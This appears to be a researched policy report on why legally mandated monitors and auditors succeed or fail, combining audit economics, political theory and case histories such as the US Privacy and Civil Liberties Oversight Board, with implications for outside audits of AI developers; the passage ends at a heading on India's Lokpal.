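# What keeps legally required independent monitors and auditors effective, and what this means for audits of AI developers

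## What independent monitors and auditors do, and how they fail

An independent monitor is a person or body whose job is to watch an organisation, continuously or at intervals, and report on it. An auditor has the narrower job of checking an organisation, called the auditee, from outside against stated criteria and issuing a report. Governments use both to learn things that an organisation has little reason to volunteer, such as how a prison treats its inmates or whether a company's accounts are true. They often require by law that a monitor exist or that an audit take place, and this legal requirement is called a mandate. A voluntary promise of monitoring or auditing is weaker because whoever made it can usually withdraw it.

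In 1977, INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, adopted the *Lima Declaration* as its founding statement of principles. The declaration describes audit as a way to reveal breaches of the rules early enough to correct them, hold the people responsible to account and make a repeat harder. Many mandates fall short of that. Some governments never set up the body that a law or treaty requires. Others leave it without members or money, and some monitors work for years but report little of what is wrong.

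### Two families

The first group is public oversight bodies, which include supervisory boards, inspectors general (who investigate their own government agency), ombudsmen (who take complaints from the public) and national audit offices. The law gives them their powers, and the state they oversee usually funds them. The Lima Declaration states that such bodies cannot be absolutely independent, because they are part of the state, but that they should have the independence their work requires.

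The second family consists of private auditors whom the law requires a company to hire. Papers differ in what they call these auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in American finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, follows the usual convention: a first-party audit is done by the company itself, a second-party audit by a business partner checking a contract, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent body. It uses "external" only for outsiders who have no contract with the auditee. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) uses "external" and "third-party" nearly the other way round, so that an "external" auditor is the hired firm and a "third-party" auditor is a researcher working without the company's approval.

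Whether an auditor is called independent matters less than the terms of its engagement. Raji and colleagues point out that an audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has few obligations afterwards.

AI developers have become the newest case because their systems now inform decisions that affect billions of people but get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers that let assessors in have mostly done so under private contracts that give the developer much influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Illinois has now passed a law requiring outside audits of the largest developers.

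### Seven steps from a law to a result

A mandate has an effect only if seven things happen, and each can fail separately. Someone must create the monitoring body, someone must appoint its members, and the body must receive funding. The auditee must give it access. The monitor must then find the problems that exist and report them, and someone must act on the report.

States sometimes fail even to create the monitors they are legally required to have. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture obliges every state that joins it to have a national body that visits prisons and other places of detention. At the end of 2024 the treaty had 94 member states. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, the treaty's international visiting body, listed 15 of them in its *Eighteenth annual report* (2025) as lacking the required monitor, some for over a decade. In an earlier annual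 report, the Subcommittee had named five states that were more than ten years late, including Benin and Nigeria, and said they "seem to lack the will" to comply. Benin and Nigeria both got a monitor in 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026).

A monitoring body also needs enough members to do its work. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) has 25 seats, and states were due to fill 13 of them on 1 October 2026. In July there were six nominees, according to GQUAL Campaign's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026). Late nominations could still close the gap, and the other 12 members would stay on in any case. Smaller boards can absorb fewer vacancies, particularly where the law sets a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act.

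Monitors can lose funding because there is no money or because someone decides to withhold it. The Subcommittee made only four of the eight country visits it had planned for 2025 because the UN was short of cash. In autumn 2025, the White House budget office withheld the 2026 funds of the council that supports and oversees the US federal inspectors general. It did so "despite funds currently being available" in the council's account, according to a letter from the council's acting chair to lawmakers, quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. A spokesperson for the budget office said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. The council's website went offline even though Congress had established the council by statute in 2008. The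 budget office later restored $4.3 million, by Senator Maria Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump Administration Restores Vital Whistleblower Resources After Pressure From Cantwell*.

Audits can fail when auditors have too little access. HireVue, a company that sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit of its own software. Raji and colleagues report that the auditor reviewed the documentation of only one candidate assessment and did not independently test the data or the models. No law required the audit, so the auditor had little leverage to get more access. A mandate gives a monitor more leverage, as when the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspended a country visit and resumed it only after the government guaranteed entry to every place of detention.

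Auditors can miss violations even when they have access. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations. The analyst attributed this partly to managers, who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them. Inspectors can also apply the same rules inconsistently. In one study, food safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review improved consistency.

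The torture treaty keeps the Subcommittee's findings confidential unless the state it visited asks for publication. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had delivered 95 reports and states had released 58, which leaves 37 that the public cannot read. A state that publishes gains access to a fund that helps pay for the recommended changes, but evidently that isn't enough incentive for every state.

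The last step is for the state to act on the report. The Subcommittee asks each state to reply within six months, listing what it has done and what it plans to do, but the reply is only the state's own account of its progress. In 2024 the Subcommittee sent out seven reports and received four replies, and none of the four states asked for its reply to be made public.

Monitoring or auditing works only if all seven steps hold, so modest weaknesses at each step add up. If each step held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all seven would hold together only about 48 percent of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because one party often controls several steps. HireVue, for example, set the scope of its audit, controlled what the auditor saw and handled publication through its own public relations staff. A step that has been met can also fail later. In 2019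 the Subcommittee published its view that legal changes in Brazil had made it impossible for the country's existing torture monitor to operate as the treaty requires, according to Scoop's *UN torture prevention body announces forthcoming visits*.

### Seven design features

Whoever drafts a mandate can try to guard against these breaks in advance. The choices available fall under seven headings.

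| Design feature | Meaning | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | An act of the legislature sets the monitor's existence and powers, so that an executive order or company decision cannot lawfully end them. | Creation and survival |
| Appointment | Who chooses the monitor or auditor, by what procedure, and what happens if a seat stays empty. | Members; honest findings |
| Removal protection | A rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons or by a stated procedure. | Members; honest findings |
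| Funding | Who pays, and who can cut or delay the money. In the auditee-pays model, the audited party chooses its auditor as well as paying it. | Money; honest findings |
| Access | The right to enter premises, obtain records and data, and question staff, together with the freedom to decide what to examine. | Access; finding problems |
| Publication | Who decides whether findings come out, when, and in what form. | Reporting |
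| Consequences, with oversight of the monitor itself | What a finding obliges the auditee or a regulator to do, and who checks the monitor's own work and can discipline it. | Action; quality of findings |

Protection against removal keeps an inspector's post from falling vacant, but it matters just as much when the report is due, because an inspector who can lose the job over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it. For the same reason, INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) asks for long, fixed terms for the heads of national audit offices (SAI stands for supreme audit institution).

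That declaration is the closest thing to an official version of the table. Its eight principles cover the legal framework, the independence and tenure of the office's leaders, a broad mandate with full discretion, unrestricted access to information, the right and duty to report, control over the content and timing of reports, follow-up on recommendations, and financial autonomy. Under the last principle, the executive should not control the audit office's resources, and an office that gets too little should be able to appeal directly to the legislature. Audit offices wrote these principles for themselves, so the list shows what auditors want and is weak evidence of what works. According to the preamble, no national audit office currently meets all of the detailed provisions.

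None of the eight principles provides for a separate body to check the auditor, an idea that is better developed in private auditing. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from it. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not. The second group mostly audited foreign companies and may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Among public bodies, the council that lost its funding in 2025 has this role, and a letter from the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2025) calls it the "watchdog of the watchdogs". Its loss of funding shows that the overseer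 needs the other six features as well.

Raji and colleagues divide the subject differently, into five categories, and give more weight to professional standards and training. They also see a difficulty with any such list, because researchers tend to study one feature at a time and the features may work only in combination. For example, good access might not help an auditor much if the auditor depends on the auditee for next year's contract.

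### What "effective" can mean

People mean at least three things when they call a monitor effective. The weakest is that it exists, with members and a budget. A stronger one is that it reports truthfully. The strongest is that the auditee behaves better because of it.

The Subcommittee's list of overdue states tracks whether countries have set up a monitor, but a country can leave the list and still have a monitor that struggles. According to UN Geneva's summary, the Subcommittee's vice-chair said that many national human rights institutions have such broad duties that they find it hard to do their assigned torture-prevention work. Other studies examine whether auditors report truthfully. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, which Raji and colleagues cite, auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. Others examine the conduct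 of the organisations being inspected. In a study of 205 public hospitals in England, patients perceived the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods.

A good result on one of these does not mean a good result on all of them. Patients in the English hospitals noticed a real improvement, so in that sense inspection worked. But if staff clean harder because inspectors are coming, the inspectors will accurately report on an unusually clean week, and a reader who takes the report as a picture of the whole year will be wrong. Truthful reports can also fail to change anything. Outside researchers found that Facebook's system for delivering job and housing advertisements discriminated against minority users. The company said it would stop, but repeated audits found the discrimination continuing.

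Counting findings doesn't help much either, because an auditor who reports no violations at a factory may have visited a well-run factory, missed the violations, or seen them and left them out. Telling these cases apart takes a backcheck, a second and independent measurement of the same factory. Even a backcheck tests only whether the report was accurate. Finding out whether the factory pollutes less the following year requires another measurement then.

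## Theory: why those who create or pay a monitor may not want it to work

The usual definition of audit quality in economics separates failing to find a problem from failing to report it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". That probability is the chance of finding a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. An auditor who finds 80 percent of breaches and reports half of those therefore scores 40 percent, the same as a less able but honest auditor who finds 40 percent and reports them all. More training or access would help the less able auditor but would do little for the one who leaves breaches unreported. DeAngelo used the chance of reporting a breach once found as her measure of independence.

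Her definition concerns quality as the market judges it, because buyers can't watch the audit. An auditor can therefore have a better reputation than it deserves. The definition also ignores false alarms, so an auditor who reported a breach at every client would score perfectly. In *Measuring audit quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng compare it with a newer definition by DeFond and Zhang, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader but harder to quantify.

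### What an honest report costs the auditor

DeAngelo thought that competition for clients could put pressure on auditors. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor learns about a client in the first year, so later audits cost less. Knowing this, firms bid below cost to win the client, a practice called low-balling, and recover the money from later fees. They lose those later profits if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning effect to be large, but a client has leverage whenever its auditor expects future profit from it, whatever the source of that profit.

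Suppose an auditor earns $1 million profit a year from a client, hopes to keep the client for four more years, and finds a serious breach. If the auditor passes the accounts anyway, it has a 90 percent chance of keeping the client for those years, which is worth $3.6 million on average. An adverse report cuts the chance to 50 percent, worth $2 million, so reporting the breach costs the auditor an expected $1.6 million. If someone exposes a false pass, the auditor pays $5 million in fines and damages. Without discounting, reporting the breach is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 32 percent ($1.6 million divided by $5 million).

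Discounting can raise or lower this threshold, depending on how soon exposure comes. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the lost profits are worth about $1.27 million today, and if exposure is immediate, the threshold drops to 25 percent. If exposure takes four years, the $5 million penalty is worth only about $3.4 million today, so it deters less and the threshold rises to 37 percent.

If a third party, such as a regulator, assigns the auditors, the client has no say in who gets next year's work. An auditor then expects to lose nothing by reporting honestly, so any chance that a dishonest report will be exposed makes honesty more profitable. The table shows how much these incentives depend on the details of the arrangement, assuming that consulting work for the client carries the same odds as the audit work.

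| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | $1.6 million | 32% |
| Client chooses the auditor and also buys consulting that earns it $1 million a year | $3.2 million | 64% |
| Third party assigns the auditor, who has no other business with the client | $0 | 0% |
| Third party assigns the auditor, but the client still buys the consulting | $1.6 million | 32% |
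| Third party assigns the auditor, and writing up a breach takes $100,000 of extra work | $0.1 million | 2% |

Assignment therefore achieves little if the client can reward the auditor in some other way. Assigned auditors also still need backchecks. If nobody ever checks, an assigned auditor neither gains nor loses by lying, so a little extra paperwork for reporting honestly could be enough reason to lie. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee can also save money by not looking very hard. The randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that paid environmental auditors from a common pool also used assignment and backchecks.

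Most auditors are probably less cynical than this calculation implies, but the experiment in *Contingent economic rents* suggests that the same pressure can work on people who believe they are being fair. It tested 73 audit partners from four of the five largest accounting firms, and varied whether the auditor had low-balled to win the client and whether the client also bought other services. The prospect of future income strengthened the partners' wish to keep the client, and they then interpreted the evidence in the client's favour before reaching a decision. Fines may not deter auditors who don't think they are doing anything wrong, which is a reason to remove the incentive instead of only raising the penalty.

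*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also describes the influence that AI developers have over their own assessments. This influence matters for both halves of DeAngelo's definition. A company can lower the chance that evaluators find a problem by controlling what they assess, and its control over payment and publication affects the chance that the public hears of one.

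### Buying a supervisor's silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a general model of this problem, with three parties. A principal, such as a factory's owner, wants output. An agent, such as the factory's manager, produces it, and the amount depends on the agent's effort and on how favourable conditions are. The principal sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can pretend they are bad and benefit by working less. The principal therefore hires a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions and sometimes learns nothing.

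In the model, the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so the only useful lie is "I found nothing". The principal can't tell that lie from an honest failure to find anything. The agent will pay the supervisor to tell it, up to the amount the agent would lose if the truth were reported.

A simplified version, with a penalty for the supervisor added, shows what it takes to stop the deal. Let D be what the agent loses if the supervisor reports the truth, and k the share of a secret payment that reaches the supervisor as something useful, since hiding a bribe is costly. Let R be the supervisor's reward for reporting, p the chance that someone uncovers a cover-up, and F the supervisor's penalty. The supervisor has no reason to sell silence if:

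R + pF ≥ kD

Suppose the agent would lose $4 million if the truth came out, and half the value of any bribe is lost before it reaches the supervisor. The agent can then offer a bribe worth at most $2 million to the supervisor. A $500,000 reward for reporting the truth, plus a 30 percent chance of a $5 million penalty for hiding it, just matches that bribe, because the expected penalty is $1.5 million.

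Each term in the formula corresponds to a remedy. The principal can pay the supervisor for proof, or raise the chance and size of the penalty. It can make secret payments harder by banning gifts and later jobs with the agent, or by rotating supervisors before they and the agent learn to trust each other. It can also reduce what the agent gains from concealment. In Tirole's model the principal does this by weakening the agent's incentives, so preventing collusion lowers output.

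The formula implies that heavier fines for auditees may produce fewer honest reports unless the checks on auditors get stronger too. Suppose a new law doubles the agent's loss from a bad report to $8 million. The agent can now offer $4 million in value, but the reward and penalty that were just enough before are worth only half of that. The model also assumes that inspectors cannot exaggerate, but a real inspector who earns a bonus for each violation may do so.

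In the auditor example, the client's "bribe" is a better chance of next year's contract rather than cash, and neither side has to mention it. The deal can also come before the inspection. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor, which leaves no hidden proof to uncover later. They show that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. It is therefore more of a worry for complicated audits, where an auditor who barely looked can plausibly blame the difficulty of the work.

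Tirole assumes that the principal wants the truth. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* drops this assumption and lets the supervisor collude with the principal as well as with the agent. A firm may then choose to deter both kinds of collusion, allow both, or deter one and allow the other. Public monitors often report to a principal that may not want the truth. A government that appoints a prison inspector also runs the prisons, and may prefer not to know what the inspector would find. Better pay for the inspector won't help much if the government prefers silence. Someone else, such as a court or an opposition party, then needs the power to make the findings public.

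### Why legislatures create weak monitors

Political scientists have looked more closely at principals who don't want results. Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his work. His explanation begins with the fact that a US law usually needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, so an agency's supporters have to compromise to win votes from people who would rather it didn't exist. In return for their votes, those opponents often ask for a structure that makes the agency slow or easy to block.

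Moe's cases include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. For workplace safety, Congress in 1970 put rule-making and inspection in the Labor Department, research in a different department, and appeals in a separate commission. It also let states run their own programmes. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it required the agency to invite outsiders to draft safety standards before it could normally write its own. There are legitimate reasons for such choices. For example, a company appealing against a fine should get a hearing from someone other than the inspector. It is therefore hard to tell from a statute alone whether Congress meant a restriction as a safeguard or as a way to make the agency less effective.

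An agency's supporters can weaken it too, because they expect to lose power some day. Wikisum's notes on a 1990 essay by Moe describe this political uncertainty as another influence on an agency's structure. A majority can protect an agency from later majorities by writing its duties and procedures into law in great detail, but the same detail makes it hard for the agency to adapt. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* models politics as a repeated game and works out when rival parties can cooperate to keep policy stable, each restraining itself because the other will return to office. Parties that can cooperate this way should have less need for such detailed laws.

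Even dull-looking procedures can have far-reaching effects. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, examines the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency at first made rules under the Act informally, but in 1977 Congress replaced this approach with an intricate set of procedures. Their later essay, *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), describes such procedures as rational attempts by elected officials to shape what agencies, courts and future elected officials will do.

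The burden of proof is one example. US law requires a drug company to prove that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency largely had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. When the evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case loses, and this continues long after the legislators who wrote the law have left office. Similarly, if a law makes inspectors announce visits in advance, or show grounds for suspicion before seeing records, it handicaps every later inspector.

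Moe doubted that Congress controls agencies as well as theories of this kind imply. According to Wikisum's notes on his critique, such theories show how control might work but not that it happens, and members of Congress can be expected to care about oversight only when it affects their chances of re-election. A legislature can therefore gain credit for a mandate without wanting its results. Voting to create a watchdog after a scandal makes the news, but checking five years later that it has enough inspectors wins few votes, and its findings may embarrass the legislators' own party or donors. Politicians can also benefit if the watchdog does badly. Miller and Moe observe that the elected officials who created, funded and oversaw American agencies gained politically by joining public complaints about them.

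A weak mandate doesn't always mean that a government wants credit without results. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for state designation as AI verifiers but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, doesn't require any developer to hire one. The text of the law fits that motive, but it also fits a more charitable explanation, that a state needs qualified verifiers before it can require anyone to use them. Benin and Nigeria got their torture monitors late, which suggests that governments can also change their minds.

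### Whether reputation could do the job

Some economists think auditors have good reason to be honest even without a regulator, because they sell credibility. A company's managers may know that their accounts are true, but investors don't. Simunic and Stein summarise earlier work by Dopuch and Simunic, who argued that honest managers will pay a credible auditor to confirm this to investors. An auditor caught approving false accounts would lose credibility, so companies would have less reason to hire it.

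DeAngelo's version explains why large firms might be more honest. A firm's other clients serve as a "collateral bond" that it forfeits if it is caught cheating for one client. Suppose the auditor in the worked example has 50 other clients, each worth $3.6 million in expected future profit, and exposure would drive away 5 percent of that business. This adds $9 million to the $5 million penalty, and the threshold for honesty falls from 32 percent to about 11 percent. With only five other clients, it falls to 27 percent. An individual partner whose pay depends on one big client may have less reason to be honest than the firm does.

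Simunic and Stein report that early tests were inconclusive. Share prices of 51 American companies that switched between large and smaller audit firms moved in the expected direction, but the average differences weren't statistically significant. The biggest audit firms charged more than others in a sample of 136 Australian companies, but not in a sample of 397 American audits.

Later evidence gives the argument more support. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether an audit firm's local offices go easier on their larger clients, as the worked example would suggest. Among companies in possible financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive, as one would expect if auditors worry more about lawsuits and reputation when a big client fails. Dependence on fees may still have an effect, but the finding shows that other pressures can outweigh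 it.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that American audit opinions are highly accurate, even though inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined. Both can be true because an auditor can do too little work and still be right about the accounts. Doxey and colleagues estimate that market losses around the disclosure of material restatements, in which companies correct serious errors, come to about 0.025 percent of average annual market value, but this estimate leaves out errors that nobody has found. American auditors also face inspections and lawsuits, so their accuracy is little evidence of what reputation would do on its own. In a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc finds that companies prefer auditors with better inspection results, which suggests that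 part of an auditor's reputation comes from the regulator.

Reputation can discipline an auditor only if someone discovers its mistakes and can then take business elsewhere. Investors can sometimes do both, although concern for reputation didn't keep credit rating agencies in check before the 2008 financial crisis. People who live next to a polluting factory don't choose its auditor, and prisoners don't choose their inspector. Customers can also mistake a narrow test for a broad endorsement. Raji and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised "100%" accuracy based on a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union, without addressing the legal and ethical problems with how it had collected photos of people's faces.

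### Independence and accountability

Protecting monitors from dismissal and budget cuts may keep outside pressure from making them dishonest, but a monitor with that protection may be lazy or biased, and voters have no way to remove it. The White House budget office made a complaint of this kind about inspectors general after withholding their council's funds. If such a complaint is true, protection shields the monitor's misconduct. But a government with something to hide would make the same complaint, and weak protection would let it get rid of an inspector who had found wrongdoing. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the complaint alone whether it is true.

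Defenders of independence reply that a law can hold monitors accountable for their conduct without letting anyone punish them for their findings. It can give the head of a monitoring body a single long term, so that the head cannot seek reappointment, and allow dismissal for proven misconduct after a hearing. It can also require the monitor to publish its findings and methods, and have another body recheck a sample of its work.

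This reply is mostly persuasive, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A government can invent misconduct, and a hearing that protects a good inspector will also protect a mediocre one. The body that rechecks the work may answer to the same people who wanted the monitor silenced. So it matters who can dismiss the monitor, as well as how hard dismissal is. That power is safer with a legislature in which the opposition must agree than with the ministry under inspection, though even this fails if all the main parties dislike the monitor.

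### Predictions

These theories lead to predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Auditors report more of the breaches they find when the auditee neither chooses nor pays them. | Backchecks find reports equally accurate under both arrangements. |
| Assignment by a third party works better when someone also rechecks the auditor's work. | Assigned auditors are just as accurate when nobody rechecks them. |
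| Heavier penalties for auditees reduce honest reporting if checks on auditors stay the same. | Reports stay accurate as the auditee's stakes rise. |
| Reputation works better where the people who rely on a report can discover errors and influence the choice of auditor. | Auditors are as accurate where errors rarely come to light. |
| Governments are slower to create and staff monitors whose findings would embarrass them. | Delays are as common for monitors that threaten nobody in power. |
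| Attacks on a monitor become more likely after damaging findings or a change of government. | Dismissals and funding cuts are unrelated to either. |
| Legal safeguards do more where courts or an opposition can enforce them. | The same safeguards work equally well where the government faces no rival power. |
| Protected monitors do better work when they must publish it and others review it. | Protected monitors do equally well without publication or review. |

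## Case histories: oversight bodies required by law but never set up or left without members

Congress has created the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board twice. The Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, many of them secret, and reports on whether they adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Since its second start in January 2008, it has spent nearly half the time with too few members to do most of this work.

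### A privacy board inside the White House

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended a board to oversee civil liberties, arguing that the government had gained a great deal of power and needed stronger checks. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but put it in the Executive Office of the President, under the president's general supervision. The president could dismiss any of the five members at will and appoint three of them without Senate confirmation. The first members took their seats in 2006. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch, 2012) reports that critics thought the board looked like a "presidential appendage".

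In 2007 White House staff edited the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first annual report to Congress without telling the members beforehand. The Washington Post reported more than 200 revisions. One deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials had considered "potentially problematic", according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a later lawsuit. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned and told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated members as its own staff. In his HuffPost article *Why I Resigned From the President's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, he warned against seeing the dispute as partisan or assuming that a Democratic administration would have behaved differently.

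Congress rewrote the law in August 2007. It moved the Board out of the president's office, required Senate confirmation for all five members, gave them six-year terms and allowed no party more than three seats. The Board also had to publish its reports as far as secrecy rules allowed. Congress deleted the clause that let the president dismiss members at will but did not specify when a president may dismiss them. It also refused, for the second time, to let the Board issue subpoenas. The Board can only ask the Attorney General to subpoena someone outside the executive branch, and an Attorney General who refuses must explain why and notify Congress.

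### Empty until 2012

The new law ended the old members' terms in January 2008, and the Board had no members for the next four and a half years. George W. Bush nominated several people in 2008, but the Senate confirmed none of them. Barack Obama nominated no one until December 2010 and took another year to name a full slate. The Senate confirmed four part-time members in August 2012 and the full-time chairman, David Medine, in May 2013. Appointment was the step that failed. Both presidents and the Senate could have moved faster, but the law gave them no deadline.

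In June 2013, a month after Medine's confirmation, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. If he had done so a year earlier, no Board would have been in place to investigate the programme. In January 2014 three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis and should end. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the statute did not authorise it, and Congress voted to end the agency's bulk collection a month later. Public anger and the lawsuits might have ended it anyway, so the Board's contribution is unclear.

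The Board was more favourable to Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. In its 2014 report, the Board found the core of that programme lawful and valuable. It had reached opposite verdicts on two programmes within six months, which is some evidence that its members were reporting what they found. Judges have also relied on the Board's work. The district court's opinion lists five appeals court decisions that refer to the Board's reports. In one of them, the judges took much of their description of Section 702 from the Board because many of the procedures remain classified.

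The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's advice had less effect in 2023, when a majority of its members recommended that agents get a court's approval before reading the results of searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Congress renewed the law in 2024 without that requirement.

### Losing the quorum

The Board needs three members for a quorum, and ordinary departures have twice left it with fewer, from January 2017 to October 2018 and again from mid-2021 to early 2022. Members saw the first gap coming and rushed to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Without a quorum, the Board cannot open or close projects, but staff can continue work that members have already approved, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

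Congress made vacancies more likely by having each six-year term run on a fixed calendar, whether or not anyone fills the seat. The Senate confirmed the computer scientist Edward Felten in October 2018 for a term that expired three months later, and had to confirm him again in June 2019. Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer, joined in July 2019 with two and a half years left in his term. Starting each term on the day of appointment would avoid this shortening, although several members' terms might then end at the same time.

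The third loss of quorum was deliberate. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump began his second term, a White House official emailed the Board's three Democrats and gave them two days to resign, without explaining why. The White House then dismissed all three, including LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had first nominated, and kept the only Republican, Beth Williams. When LeBlanc asked for the formal document dismissing him, the official replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

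### The LeBlanc case

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the district court ruled the dismissals unlawful. He accepted that the law contains no explicit limit on removal, but inferred one from the Board's structure and function. Congress had taken the Board out of the president's office and deleted the clause allowing members to be dismissed at will. Walton ordered the government to treat both men as members.

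The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended his order six weeks later. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), it reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials, and that this law contains no such language. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but the Board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten also argued that their removal left the Board unable to perform its legal duties. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about other agencies and had still kept the dismissed officials out.

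The full appeals court declined to reconsider the stay, and the judges then put the case on hold until *Trump v. Slaughter* was decided (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for officers of agencies with significant executive power (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, 2026). The removed Board members might fall outside that ruling because they only give advice, but they would still have to show that the 2007 law protects them. Their lawyer argued in November 2026 that the changes Congress made in 2007 show it intended to do so (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The stay of July 2025 keeps them off the Board until the panel decides.

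A victory might not give the Board enough members to act. The law lets members stay for up to a year after their terms expire, but Felten's extra year ended in January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to 2028, but he and Williams would be only two members, one short of a quorum, unless the president and Senate had filled other seats.

Before they were dismissed, the two men had been working on a new report on Section 702, which Congress had to renew or let lapse in April 2026. They told the court that the Board was very unlikely to finish it in time without them. The government called this speculation, and the staff did publish a report that month. FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that welcomed the findings as a strong case for renewal. The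 searches may well have become rarer and more careful, so a favourable report doesn't prove that the staff were timid. However, the law requires the Board's reports to Congress to include minority views, and a staff report contains no votes or dissents from a bipartisan board, so readers have less evidence for judging whether the staff left anything out.

### A Medicare board with no members

Nobody ever served on the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and abolished in February 2018. It was meant to propose ways to slow the growth of spending per patient in Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017). It was more a cost-cutting body than a monitor, but its 15 members needed the same approval from the president and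 Senate as members of the privacy board. The president also had to consult congressional leaders about 12 of them, and in 2013 the Republican leaders of both chambers refused to suggest anyone.

Obama could have nominated members anyway, but he had little reason to. The board had to propose cuts only if Medicare spending was growing faster than a set target, and in those years it wasn't. If cuts came due and the board had proposed none, the law required the health secretary to write them. Leaving the board empty would therefore have given that power to a member of Obama's own cabinet. It would also have avoided a Senate fight over nominations.

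*Goodbye, IPAB* (AJMC, 2018) reports "almost universal opposition" to the board from the health care and medical communities. The anaesthesiologists' professional society objected to unelected, unaccountable appointees having sweeping powers, and to cuts that would fall mostly on doctors because hospitals were exempt until 2020 (ASA, 2018). John McDonough, who helped draft the Act, described the opponents of its cost controls as "groups that would have faced the sharp end" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Several ACA cost-check measures repealed, delayed*, 2018).

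The payment board's proposals would have taken effect unless Congress passed a substitute, whereas the privacy board can only advise. The payment board's opponents therefore had much more to gain from keeping it empty. But no cuts were ever required, so leaving it empty did little practical harm.

### India's Lokpal

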